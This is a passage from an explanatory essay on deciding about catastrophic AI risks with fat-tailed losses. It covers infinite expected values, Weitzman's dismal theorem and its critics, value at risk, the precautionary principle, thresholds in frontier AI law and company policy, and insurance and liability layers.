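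Bates was right that an average can leave out information that matters for planning. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and its probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The expected loss is about $5 billion, so a safeguard that costs $4 billion and removes the risk is worth buying. Using the geometric mean of the probabilities, about 1%, would put the expected loss at only about $1 billion and wrongly make the safeguard seem too expensive. But if research could first show which probability was correct, the developer would buy the safeguard only in the dangerous case and otherwise accept an expected loss of $0.1 billion. The average cost would fall from $4 billion to $2.05 billion, so the research would be worth up to $1.95 billion.

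## Expected value when variance or the mean is infinite

If a deployment's losses have infinite variance but a finite mean, a decision-maker can still subtract the expected loss from the benefit and rank the deployment against other options. But infinite variance weakens one common argument for deciding by expected value, which appeals to long-run averages. An infinite mean is a more serious problem because options with very different risks can then have the same expected value of minus infinity. If benefits and losses both have infinite means, the expected net value may be undefined.

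### Two arguments for expected value

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, describes the two standard arguments for choosing the option with the highest expected value. One appeals to the law of large numbers. As a series of independent choices gets longer, the probability that maximizing expected value does better than any given alternative approaches 1. Tarsney reports a general consensus that this argument fails, partly because it assumes an infinite series of choices, which nobody faces.

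Infinite variance strengthens that objection, because averages settle so slowly. A decision about a single irreversible catastrophe has no long run at all.

Expected value can also look misleading for one-off choices. In the earlier two-outcome example, a system that runs 100 million times before being retired has an expected net value of −100 million. But it has an 82% chance of causing no catastrophe, in which case approving it turns out well, so someone who cares about the most likely result would approve it.

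The same is true of fire insurance, which most buyers never need. A regulator who approved even a short series of ten unrelated systems of this kind would have an 86% chance of at least one catastrophe and a 59% chance that total losses exceeded total benefits.

The other argument starts from rules for consistent choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some numerical measure of outcomes, called utility. Under the independence axiom, for example, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B if the other 90% is the same in both gambles. None of the axioms mentions variance or repetition, so the argument applies to single choices and to losses with infinite variance.

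But the axioms leave open how utility depends on harm. Tarsney points out that someone who cares only about saving lives could satisfy the axioms and still prefer a 51% chance of saving ten people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. The axioms therefore don't show that a regulator should minimise average deaths per deployment. That conclusion also requires the judgement that every additional death is equally bad, however many others die.

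Infinite variance can matter if a loss ten times as large is more than ten times as bad. Suppose the badness of a loss L is L^p, with p above 1. For Pareto losses with a minimum of 1 and tail index α, the expected badness is α / (α − p) when p is below α, and infinite otherwise. With α = 1.2, the expected loss is 6. If a tenfold loss is 12.6 times as bad (p = 1.1), the expected badness is 12, and if it is 15.8 times as bad (p = 1.2), the expected badness is infinite. If badness is proportional to the square of the loss, its expected value is finite only when the variance is finite.

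### Comparing options with infinite expected losses

The St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738, is the classic example of an infinite mean. In a version with losses, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the loss is $2ⁿ. Each possible value of n therefore adds $1 to the expected loss, which is infinite because n has no upper limit. The loss distribution has a tail exponent of 1.

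Suppose a safeguard prevents the whole loss half the time. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the expected loss does not change, and expected value gives no reason to install the safeguard. It also gives no reason to prefer a 1% chance of playing this game to a 99% chance.

A ceiling on the loss makes comparison possible again. If the loss can't exceed $2³³, about $8.6 billion, the expected loss is $34 and the safeguard is worth $17. Every real loss in lives or money has a ceiling, but that doesn't limit how bad the loss can be, so an infinite mean may not be only a defect of idealised models.

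### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the expected cost of a catastrophe can be infinite even though a society can't lose more than everything it has. He called this result the dismal theorem. Climate change is his main example, but he lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen risks that might have a comparable worst case.

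Let C be future consumption after subtracting all damage, as a multiple of today's consumption. Weitzman starts with a standard utility function,

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η),

where η (eta) measures aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption then adds C^(−η) to utility. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%.

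He then asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Writing Y for the logarithm of C, which measures growth, the answer is

E[M] = β · E[C^(−η)] = β · E[e^(−ηY)],

where β is a discount factor for the future. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this is finite:

E[M] = β · exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

The next step is to admit that nobody knows s. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, works through the case in which analysts estimate s from n past observations, starting from a standard prior that favours no particular scale. Averaging the normal curve over the remaining uncertainty about s gives a Student's t distribution, whose density is proportional to

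(1 + (y − μ)² / (nv))^(−(n+1)/2),

where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. It looks much like the normal curve near the centre but has power-law tails. With ten observations, the probability of growth more than ten estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 1.3 million. If s were known, it would be about 1 in 10²³.

E[M] is the integral of this density times e^(−ηy). Far below the mean, the density falls only as a power of the distance, while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. Their product eventually grows, so the integral is infinite for any finite number of observations. Weitzman extends the result to nearly any growth distribution with an unknown scale, and to any utility function whose risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero. The mechanism resembles the earlier example in which an unknown rate turned exponential losses into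 a power law.

The infinite E[M] is the expected value of one extra unit. Whether total expected utility is plus or minus infinity depends on η. The t distribution also has a fat upper tail, so expected future consumption is infinite too. If η is above 1, utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, and its expectation is minus infinity, while if η is below 1, the bounds are reversed and the expectation is plus infinity.

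The number of observations matters more in practice than the theorem suggests. When growth varies only modestly, the product starts to rise at roughly (n + 1)/η below the mean of Y. With η = 2 and ten observations, consumption at that point is about 0.4% of its central estimate. With 100 observations, it is about 10^(−22) of the central estimate, too little to keep anyone alive, so any sensible minimum level of consumption would remove the problem. The theorem is therefore most relevant where evidence about the scale of possible harm is scarce. Billions of routine uses of AI may provide little such evidence.

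### What survival is worth

Weitzman himself puts a floor under consumption, a level D at which people die, and ties it to the value of survival. Let V be the rate at which a society trades consumption against the risk of its own destruction, so that V = 100 means accepting an extra 1-in-10,000 risk in return for 1% more consumption. When η is 2, the floor is

D = 1 / (1 + V).

Common estimates of the value of a single human life imply a V of about 100, which puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman suspects the right V for civilisation is much higher. Society should pay at most a share qV / (1 + qV) of its consumption to remove a risk of destruction with probability q.

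| Probability of destruction | V = 100 | V = 1,000 | V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The 83% figure is Weitzman's, and the others come from the formula. The answer is now finite, but it still depends on a number that nobody can measure. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the justified spending ranges from 1% to 50% of all consumption.

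### Nordhaus's reply and later work

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus (2009) accepted the theorem's mathematics but concluded that its conditions are limited and exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. McKitrick, in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, attributes the result to a mathematical curiosity in an insurance formula.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that a fat tail alone does not make expected values infinite. Suppose 1/C, which becomes large when consumption C collapses, has a power-law tail with exponent a, and let η measure risk aversion. Expected utility is then finite if η is below a + 1, and the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite if η is below a. An infinite result therefore requires a very fat tail, very strong risk aversion, or both.

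To measure the tail, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of at least 15%, the exponent was 4.22. For falls of more than 70%, it was 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75. At an exponent of 3, expected utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than researchers normally observe. (He applies the same threshold to the value of an extra unit, but his formula puts that threshold at 3.)

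These data describe national disasters, during which other countries could still offer trade and aid. Losses from global catastrophes might have a fatter tail. The observations also overlap in time, and the most extreme ones all come from Liberia.

Nordhaus also objects to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad, because it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive. A further objection is that Weitzman's model contains no policy to evaluate. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would be equally bad under every policy and would not affect the choice between policies.

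Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He replied that analysts can easily remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but that the result then depends heavily on how they do so. His reply seems right for risks of around 1 in 10,000 or more, as the table shows, but it is much weaker for extremely small risks.

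Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, assessed the wider debate, in which some critics had noted that an infinite value for the first extra unit of future consumption shows only that society should set something aside for the future. A starving person might give almost anything for a first meal but much less for the hundredth. If society can transfer consumption to the future with certainty, it should still transfer less than everything.

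Millner doubts that such certainty is available, since a catastrophe could destroy what people had saved. He therefore lets policy change the probabilities of different temperatures. In one published model, the probability density of warming T falls as T^(−2). If consumption falls as T^(−γ), expected utility is finite only when

η < 1 + 1/γ.

Nordhaus's own climate model uses γ = 2, which puts the limit on η at 1.5, and one of Weitzman's estimates, γ = 6.7, lowers it to 1.15. Both limits are below the η of 2 that Nordhaus and Weitzman each use elsewhere. With γ = 2, the implied tail exponent for 1/C is 0.5, far lower than the exponents in Nordhaus's output data. A policy that made the temperature tail thinner could restore a finite result, as could a physical limit on warming. Nordhaus argues from ice-core records that such a limit exists, at about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide.

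Millner finds the criticism of the utility function more persuasive. Other standard utility functions give finite results even with fat tails. But choosing one requires a view about how bad a catastrophe would be for society, and surveys of individuals may not be enough to determine that. Millner shows that total social welfare can have no lower limit even when every individual's utility has one, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total.

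### When benefits and losses both have infinite means

Suppose a technology's benefits and losses are independent, and each follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 and a minimum of 1. Both means are infinite, so expected net value is undefined. Now suppose benefits above a ceiling G count as G, and losses above a ceiling H count as H. The expected benefit is 1 + ln G and the expected loss is 1 + ln H, so the expected net value is

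ln(G / H).

Expected net value is −2.3 if the loss ceiling is ten times the benefit ceiling, and +2.3 if the benefit ceiling is ten times the loss ceiling. Raising both ceilings a millionfold would not change either result. If the ceilings were a trillion and ten trillion, a record of a million deployments could not help show which was higher, because the largest recorded values would typically be around a million.

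The symmetric Cauchy distribution, whose expectation is also undefined, shows the effect on averages. Its characteristic function is e^(−|k|). Averaging n independent draws divides k by n and raises the function to the power n, which gives

(e^(−|k|/n))ⁿ = e^(−|k|).

The average therefore has the same distribution as a single draw. The chance that it lies more than 10 from the centre is 6.3%, whether the record contains one observation or a billion. The law of large numbers does not apply because the distribution has no mean.

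A standard Cauchy variable has no mean because the average depends on where the tails are cut off. Equal cut-offs on both sides give zero by symmetry. Counting gains up to 2A and losses up to A gives about ln 2 / π, or +0.22, when A is large, and counting losses twice as far as gains gives −0.22.

The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, produces the same problem from a coin. If the first head comes on toss n, the player receives $2ⁿ/n when n is odd and pays $2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

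1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which adds up to ln 2, or about $0.69. But the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, which means that the total depends on the order of addition. Taking one gain and then four losses, over and over, gives a total of zero. Taking one gain and then 16 losses gives −$0.69. Nothing in the description of the game makes one order correct, so the question of whether it is worth playing has no answer in terms of expected value.

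### Proposed repairs and their costs

The most common repair is to bound utility, so that no outcome can be better or worse than some fixed amount. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits the mathematician Karl Menger with first proposing this in 1934, and reports a theorem by Kenneth Arrow that the usual conditions for expected utility imply that utility is bounded. If utility had no upper limit, someone could construct a gamble with a 1/2 chance of an outcome worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, and so on. The gamble would have infinite expected utility, and so would any chance of playing it, however small. This violates the continuity axiom, under which a small enough chance of a better prize can't outweigh a modest improvement that is certain. The same reasoning rules out unlimited losses.

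A drawback of bounded utility is that it also changes judgements about finite harms. Suppose the badness of L deaths is proportional to 1 − e^(−L/K), with K equal to one billion. Eight billion deaths then count as only 2% worse than four billion. The choice of K can also determine whether expected net value is positive or negative, much as a ceiling on losses can.

Another approach is to compare options without giving each one a value. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory (2008) takes the difference between two options' outcomes in every possible situation and calculates the expected value of those differences. If two systems would cause the same St Petersburg loss in every situation, but one also costs $1 more, the cheaper one is better by exactly $1. Under this theory, the safeguard that halves the chance of loss is also better than no safeguard. The theory's weakness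 is that its results depend on which outcomes of the two options occur together. If separate coins determined the two systems' losses, the differences would have no expected value, and the theory could not rank the systems.

Kenny Easwaran's weak expectations (2008) are based on long-run averages. A gamble has a weak expectation if, as the number of plays grows, the probability that the average payment is close to one particular number approaches 1. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, even though it has no ordinary expectation. The Cauchy distribution has neither, because its averages never settle near one number. The main drawback of this approach is that it has the same difficulties as the long-run argument. After a million plays of the Pasadena game, there is still about a 6% chance that a single payment has moved the average by more than $1, which is more than the game is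 supposedly worth.

#### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney proposes using only stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. This test doesn't use expected values, so it works when means are infinite or undefined. The safeguard that prevents a St Petersburg loss half the time is better by this test, because it makes a loss of every size less likely.

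Dominance alone does not settle most choices. For example, neither option dominates in a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death, but the gamble is more likely to save two people.

Tarsney's main result is that uncertainty about the value in the rest of the world can change this. Suppose the chooser cares about total value and is unsure how much there is apart from this choice. The gamble helps reach any target total x if the background total is up to two units below x and the two lives are saved. It hurts if the background total is less than one unit above x and the death occurs. If the background distribution is wide and its tails fall no faster than exponentially, the gamble improves the chance of reaching every target, and so dominates.

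The required uncertainty is modest. Tarsney uses a background distribution with exponential tails and a 95% interval of plus or minus 500 lives. If the chance of one death stays at 50%, expected value favours the gamble when the chance of saving two lives is above 25%. Dominance requires taking the gamble when that chance is above about 25.2%.

Small probabilities of enormous payoffs have much less effect, which Tarsney considers an advantage, but this may be a drawback for catastrophes. Suppose a deployment saves one life unless it causes a disaster. With the same background distribution, dominance never requires rejecting the deployment if the chance of disaster is below about 0.6%, however many people would die. Making the background distribution 1,000 times wider lowers that threshold to about 6 in a million. A developer who followed only dominance could accept some risks of human extinction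 that expected value would rule out.

#### Hyperreal expectations

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) keeps expected values but extends the number system to the hyperreals, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, such as ω (omega), 2ω and √ω. These obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Ord adds up the terms of an infinite sum to the ω-th term, instead of taking a limit as standard mathematics does. The St Petersburg game then has an expected value of log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite, but a half chance of playing is worth exactly half as much, so the safeguard has value again.

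The method also gives the Cauchy distribution a mean of zero, because it adds up values from −ω to ω and so treats both tails equally. Adding them up from −ω to 2ω would give about 0.22, as in the calculation with finite cut-offs. Using hyperreal numbers therefore makes the choice of cut-off explicit, but it does not justify equal cut-offs for a technology's benefits and harms. Ord acknowledges that there is no principled reason yet for choosing ω as the endpoint.

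The sign of some sums also depends on a technical choice made in constructing the hyperreals. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either about ω/2 or exactly −ω/2. Any positive real probability of a prize worth ω is better than the St Petersburg game. This preference violates the continuity axiom unless probabilities can also be infinitely small.

Ord argues that if someone accepts these drawbacks, infinite expectations are no longer a reason for them to adopt bounded utility. Among other things, bounded utility rules out the view that each additional happy life has the same value regardless of how many others exist.

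### Pascal's mugging

Even when every expectation is finite, expected value can depend heavily on very unlikely outcomes. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging (2009), an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an astronomically large reward. The man thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive.

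Tarsney gives a less fanciful version. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, an action with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing such a future has an expected value of 10²⁰ lives. Maximizing expected value would therefore put that action ahead of saving everyone alive today. Tarsney thinks a rational person may choose the action but does not have to.

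Critics can make the same charge against fat-tailed safety arguments. If a large enough imagined loss can outweigh any benefit, someone could block any technology by describing a disaster and refusing to rule it out.

One response is to ignore outcomes below some probability threshold, but the result then depends on how finely an analyst divides them. A 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe could be split into 1,000 scenarios with a probability of one in 10 million each, all below a threshold of one in a million. Repeated use creates a similar problem, because a risk that is negligible per use can become large over a billion uses. A threshold makes sense only for the total probability of harm from the whole decision.

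The charge of Pascal's mugging is also weak when the total probability of catastrophe is not tiny. Weitzman roughly estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. Nordhaus disputed how he had derived these figures, but neither treated them as too small to matter. In the 2022 survey on AI risk, different ways of combining the answers gave probabilities of catastrophe between about 1.6% and 18.7%. Those numbers may be wrong, but that is a dispute about evidence, and someone who rejects Pascal's mugging could still take them seriously.

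A substantial chance of some catastrophe does not fully answer the objection, because most of the expected harm may still come from much rarer and larger ones. Nordhaus suggests a way to check this, which he illustrates with rules on how far from an earthquake fault people may build. Analysts first find the best distance while ignoring earthquakes with an annual probability below 1%, then repeat the analysis with thresholds of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, the remaining, rarer earthquakes don't affect the decision. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the decision depends on ever rarer events.

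We can apply this check to the earlier example, in which an AI catastrophe occurs once every 20 years, with a median loss of $1 billion, a tail exponent of 0.7 and a ceiling of $100 trillion. The full expected loss is $2.6 billion a year, compared with a benefit of $500 million. If we leave out losses so large that they occur less than once in 1,000 years, the expected loss falls to about $190 million, and the system looks worthwhile. If we leave out only those that occur less than once in 10,000 years, the expected loss is about $580 million, which exceeds the benefit. The decision therefore depends on events with annual probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and aircraft engineers already plan for events with far lower probabilities.

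## Decision rules that do not rest on average harm

Regulators of banks, insurers, chemical plants and nuclear reactors also have to judge losses too rare to average. Many of their rules limit something other than the mean, such as the loss in a bad year or the chance of exceeding a stated harm. Most of these rules are easier to check than an average because they don't depend on the size of the rarest losses.

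### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk at level p is the smallest amount that a loss has at least a probability p of not exceeding. If the 99% value at risk is $10 million, at least 99% of outcomes cost $10 million or less. For a Pareto loss with minimum m and tail exponent α, it is

m · (1 − p)^(−1/α).

As Chen and Wang point out, this is finite even when the mean is infinite.

Data can put an upper limit on value at risk without any assumption about the tail. The largest of n independent losses is below the 99% value at risk only if all n are, and the probability of that is at most 0.99ⁿ. With 299 losses, this probability is just under 5%, so an analyst can be 95% confident that the 99% value at risk is no higher than the largest loss observed. Contamination with a one-in-100-million chance of disaster, which defeats tests of the mean, barely changes the 99th percentile.

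Putting an upper limit on rarer losses requires longer records. According to Trout and colleagues, capital rules typically require insurers to withstand a 1-in-200-year loss. Insurers would need 598 independent years of data to limit that loss from yearly totals alone, so they have to rely on models.

Value at risk does not reflect the size of losses beyond it. Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-250 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss and causes no other losses. Its expected loss is $4 billion a year, but its value at risk at the 1-in-200-year level is zero. A developer could meet a limit on value at risk by making disasters slightly rarer and much larger.

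Systems that each pass a value-at-risk test can also fail it when assessed together. If two independent systems each have a 0.6% chance of a $1 billion loss, each has a 99% value at risk of zero. The chance of at least one such loss is about 1.2%, so their combined value at risk is $1 billion. For independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, the combined value at risk exceeds the sum of the separate values at every level.

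Expected shortfall at level p is the average loss in the worst 1 − p of cases, so it takes account of the size of extreme losses. Pareto losses above any threshold follow a Pareto distribution with the same α and that threshold as the minimum, so expected shortfall is α / (α − 1) times the value at risk. The multiple is 1.5 when α is 3 and 6 when α is 1.2. When α is 1 or less, expected shortfall is infinite.

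The table applies both measures to the earlier AI catastrophe with a median loss of $1 billion.

| Assumed severity distribution | 90% value at risk | 90% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $3.3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Pareto, α = 2 | $2.2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | $3.8 billion | $23 billion |
| Pareto, α = 0.7, ceiling of $10 trillion | $10 billion | $240 billion |
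| Pareto, α = 0.7, ceiling of $100 trillion | $10 billion | $500 billion |

The values at risk differ by a factor of less than five, and the expected shortfalls by a factor of more than 100. Proving that expected shortfall is low is no easier than proving that expected loss is low. Expected shortfall is never smaller than expected loss, so a valid upper limit on it would also be an upper limit on expected loss. Bahadur and Savage's theorem rules out such a limit unless the analyst assumes something about the tail.

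Range value at risk averages the quantiles between two levels, such as 90% and 99%. It stays finite for any tail, but only because it leaves out the most extreme cases, which in this example are the worst 1%.

### Limits on the probability of a stated harm

A regulator can instead name a harm and limit how often it may happen. In guidance from 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity.

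Data can support such a limit more easily than a limit on the mean, because each year either has such an accident or does not, so a valid upper confidence bound on the yearly probability exists however fat the tail is. By the rule of three, about 15,000 plant-years without such an accident would support the British limit with 95% confidence. A thousand similar plants could accumulate that record in 15 years if their accidents were independent.

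The number of independent trials may be far smaller than the number of AI deployments, because a trigger they all share may have only one chance a year to appear. The risk limit also has to cover the whole deployment, because a tiny risk per query can add up over a billion queries.

A single limit treats an accident with 50 deaths and one with 50 million alike. Regulators can deal with this by setting a lower limit for each larger harm. Dutch guidance for chemical sites long used a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents with at least ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for those with at least 100. The permitted frequency of accidents with N or more deaths is then

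F(N) = 0.001 / N².

Meeting this limit at every N would also limit a site's expected loss. The expected number of deaths per year from accidents with at least ten deaths is 10 · F(10) plus the area under the curve beyond 10, which comes to at most 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002. This total is finite because the permitted frequency falls as N^(−2), which in effect requires a tail exponent of at least 2. If the permitted frequency fell only as 1/N from the same starting point, the expected number of deaths would have no upper limit unless there were a ceiling on deaths per accident. With a ceiling of 8 billion, the expected number could be about ten times as high as under the N^(−2) limit.

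But showing that a site meets the limit for 100 deaths would take about 30 million years without such an accident. Engineers therefore calculate such frequencies from models of how equipment fails, and the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger than the frequency it gives.

### The precautionary principle

When neither data nor a trusted model can show that severe harm is unlikely, a regulator could refuse permission until the developer shows that the technology is safe. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb and four co-authors defend this rule only for actions that might cause ruin, meaning irreversible harm on a global scale. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. They argue that when losses are fat-tailed, a lack of evidence of harm is weak evidence of safety.

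Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them, and a benefit can't compensate for ruin if nobody is left to enjoy it. With an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of avoiding ruin for 10,000 years is about 37%.

A regulator applying the precautionary principle has to judge whether harm could spread without limit, but doesn't need to estimate a mean or a tail exponent. Taleb and his co-authors would apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to individual nuclear plants, whose accidents they regard as local. The judgement is harder for AI because copies of one model can fail together around the world, but experts disagree about whether any such failure could be irreversible.

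In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including inaction. Refusing nuclear power, for example, may mean burning more coal, which has its own risks. Restricting the principle to global ruin answers much of this objection, since few activities could plausibly cause it. But deciding which activities could plausibly do so still requires a judgement about probability, because someone can imagine a route to ruin for almost any technology.

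A regulator who applies the narrow version can also overlook the danger of delaying a technology that would reduce other risks of ruin. Suppose humanity faces an extinction risk of 2 in 10,000 per year, and a new technology would halve it but carries a one-off extinction risk of 1 in 1,000. Over a century, the total risk is about 2.0% without the technology and 1.1% with it. A regulator who looked only at the new risk would choose the more dangerous option. The example shows that justifying a ban also requires comparing risks, but it doesn't show that delaying AI is a mistake, because these probabilities are as hard to estimate for AI as any others.

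### Thresholds in law and company policy

Most rules for frontier AI combine a severe harm with a test of a model's capabilities. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by severity. Its definition, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

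The words "foreseeable and material" imply that the risk can't be negligible, but the law gives no probability. Britain's industrial guidance attaches a frequency to a similar number of deaths. California instead requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to explain how they assess and reduce that risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same casualty and dollar figures, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), current law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must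 meet before release. The $1 billion figure therefore determines which risks a developer must assess and report, but it doesn't limit how much risk the developer may take.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to a rule for accepting risk. Developers who sign it agree to define tiers for each systemic risk, based on a model's capabilities and optionally on its tendencies or on risk estimates. They must leave a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words, and the Code sets no maximum for either. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts have not agreed on a definition.

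Company frameworks, which change often, rely even more on capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and tied safeguards to "High" and "Critical" capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 defined some of its critical capability levels by "additional expected harm at severe scale", but gave no figure for it.

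| Rule | Severity | Probability | Capability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material"; no number | Developer sets thresholds | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer estimates it | Developer estimates it; no maximum | Developer sets tiers | No limit |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | High and Critical levels | None |
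| Anthropic, 2025 | No number | None | Thresholds for stronger safeguards | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe"; no number | None | Critical capability levels | Mentioned; no number |

xAI's framework of August 2025 did include a numerical rate. It aimed for models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Testers can support a limit like that with 59 independent refusals in a row, but it limits how often a model answers a test question, not how often anyone dies.

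Developers can test whether a model crosses a capability threshold before any disaster occurs. The test doesn't require an estimate of average harm, and the tail of the loss distribution doesn't affect its result. But the threshold doesn't account for how many people would misuse the capability, how often they would succeed, or how much damage they would do. Two models with the same test score can pose very different risks if one has a thousand times as many users or weaker safeguards. A test can also miss a capability that users later find a way to bring out.

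### What insurers will cover

Insurance is a practical test of whether anyone can price these risks, because an insurer that underestimates expected loss loses money. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above that. For comparison, they put US losses from the September 11 attacks at roughly $150 billion and from the COVID-19 pandemic at about $20 trillion, in 2026 dollars. They think insurers could offer a single business billions of dollars in cover by 2030, but only for more ordinary failures.

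An insurer's refusal to cover a technology shows that low average losses so far aren't enough to persuade the people who would have to pay for rare, extreme losses. It doesn't prove that the technology does more harm than good, because insurers also avoid risks that would hit many customers at once or require too much capital.

Insurers can cover part of a fat-tailed risk by limiting what they pay. If a loss is L and the policy limit is C, the insurer pays whichever is smaller, so its expected payment is finite even if the mean of L is infinite. In the earlier example with α = 0.7 and a ceiling of $100 trillion, the mean loss per catastrophe is $52 billion. With a limit of $50 billion, the insurer's mean payment is about $4.5 billion. The other 91% of the mean loss falls on victims, the developer or the government.

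A legal cap on liability does the same for a developer, and so does bankruptcy, since a company can't pay out more than it has. With one catastrophe every 20 years, a developer liable for at most $50 billion would expect to pay about $230 million a year. If it earned $500 million a year from the system, deployment would be profitable for the developer even though the total expected loss is $2.6 billion a year. Raising the maximum possible loss from $10 trillion to $100 trillion doubles the total expected loss but doesn't change the amount the developer expects to pay. An affordable premium is therefore evidence only about losses within the insured layer.

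#### Sharing the tail with the public

The Price-Anderson Act, a US law on nuclear accidents, divides losses into layers. As Trout and colleagues describe it, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The table applies those layers to the same AI catastrophe with a median loss of $1 billion.

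| Who pays | Share of expected loss if α = 2 | Share if α = 0.7, with a ceiling of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers, first $0.5 billion | 35% | 1% |
| Industry, next $13 billion | 62% | 4% |
| Government, everything above | 3% | 95% |

The government's promise is a minor supplement to private insurance if the tail is thinner, but the public bears almost all the expected loss if it is fatter. Records of ordinary incidents can't show which column is more accurate.

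Trout and colleagues support a similar arrangement for AI. They argue that the government is already society's insurer of last resort, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If it committed to help in advance, it could set conditions in return, such as security requirements or contributions to the cost. They also warn that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, seems to have encouraged risk-taking.

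Frontier developers could cover more of the middle layer themselves. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger AI insurance market. Members would have reason to monitor each other, since each would pay for the others' failures. But a pool with only a few members, whose models may share the same weaknesses, can't spread a very large loss far.

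Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The issuer has to hold the full amount in advance, which makes this cover expensive. Trout and colleagues put catastrophe bonds at about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

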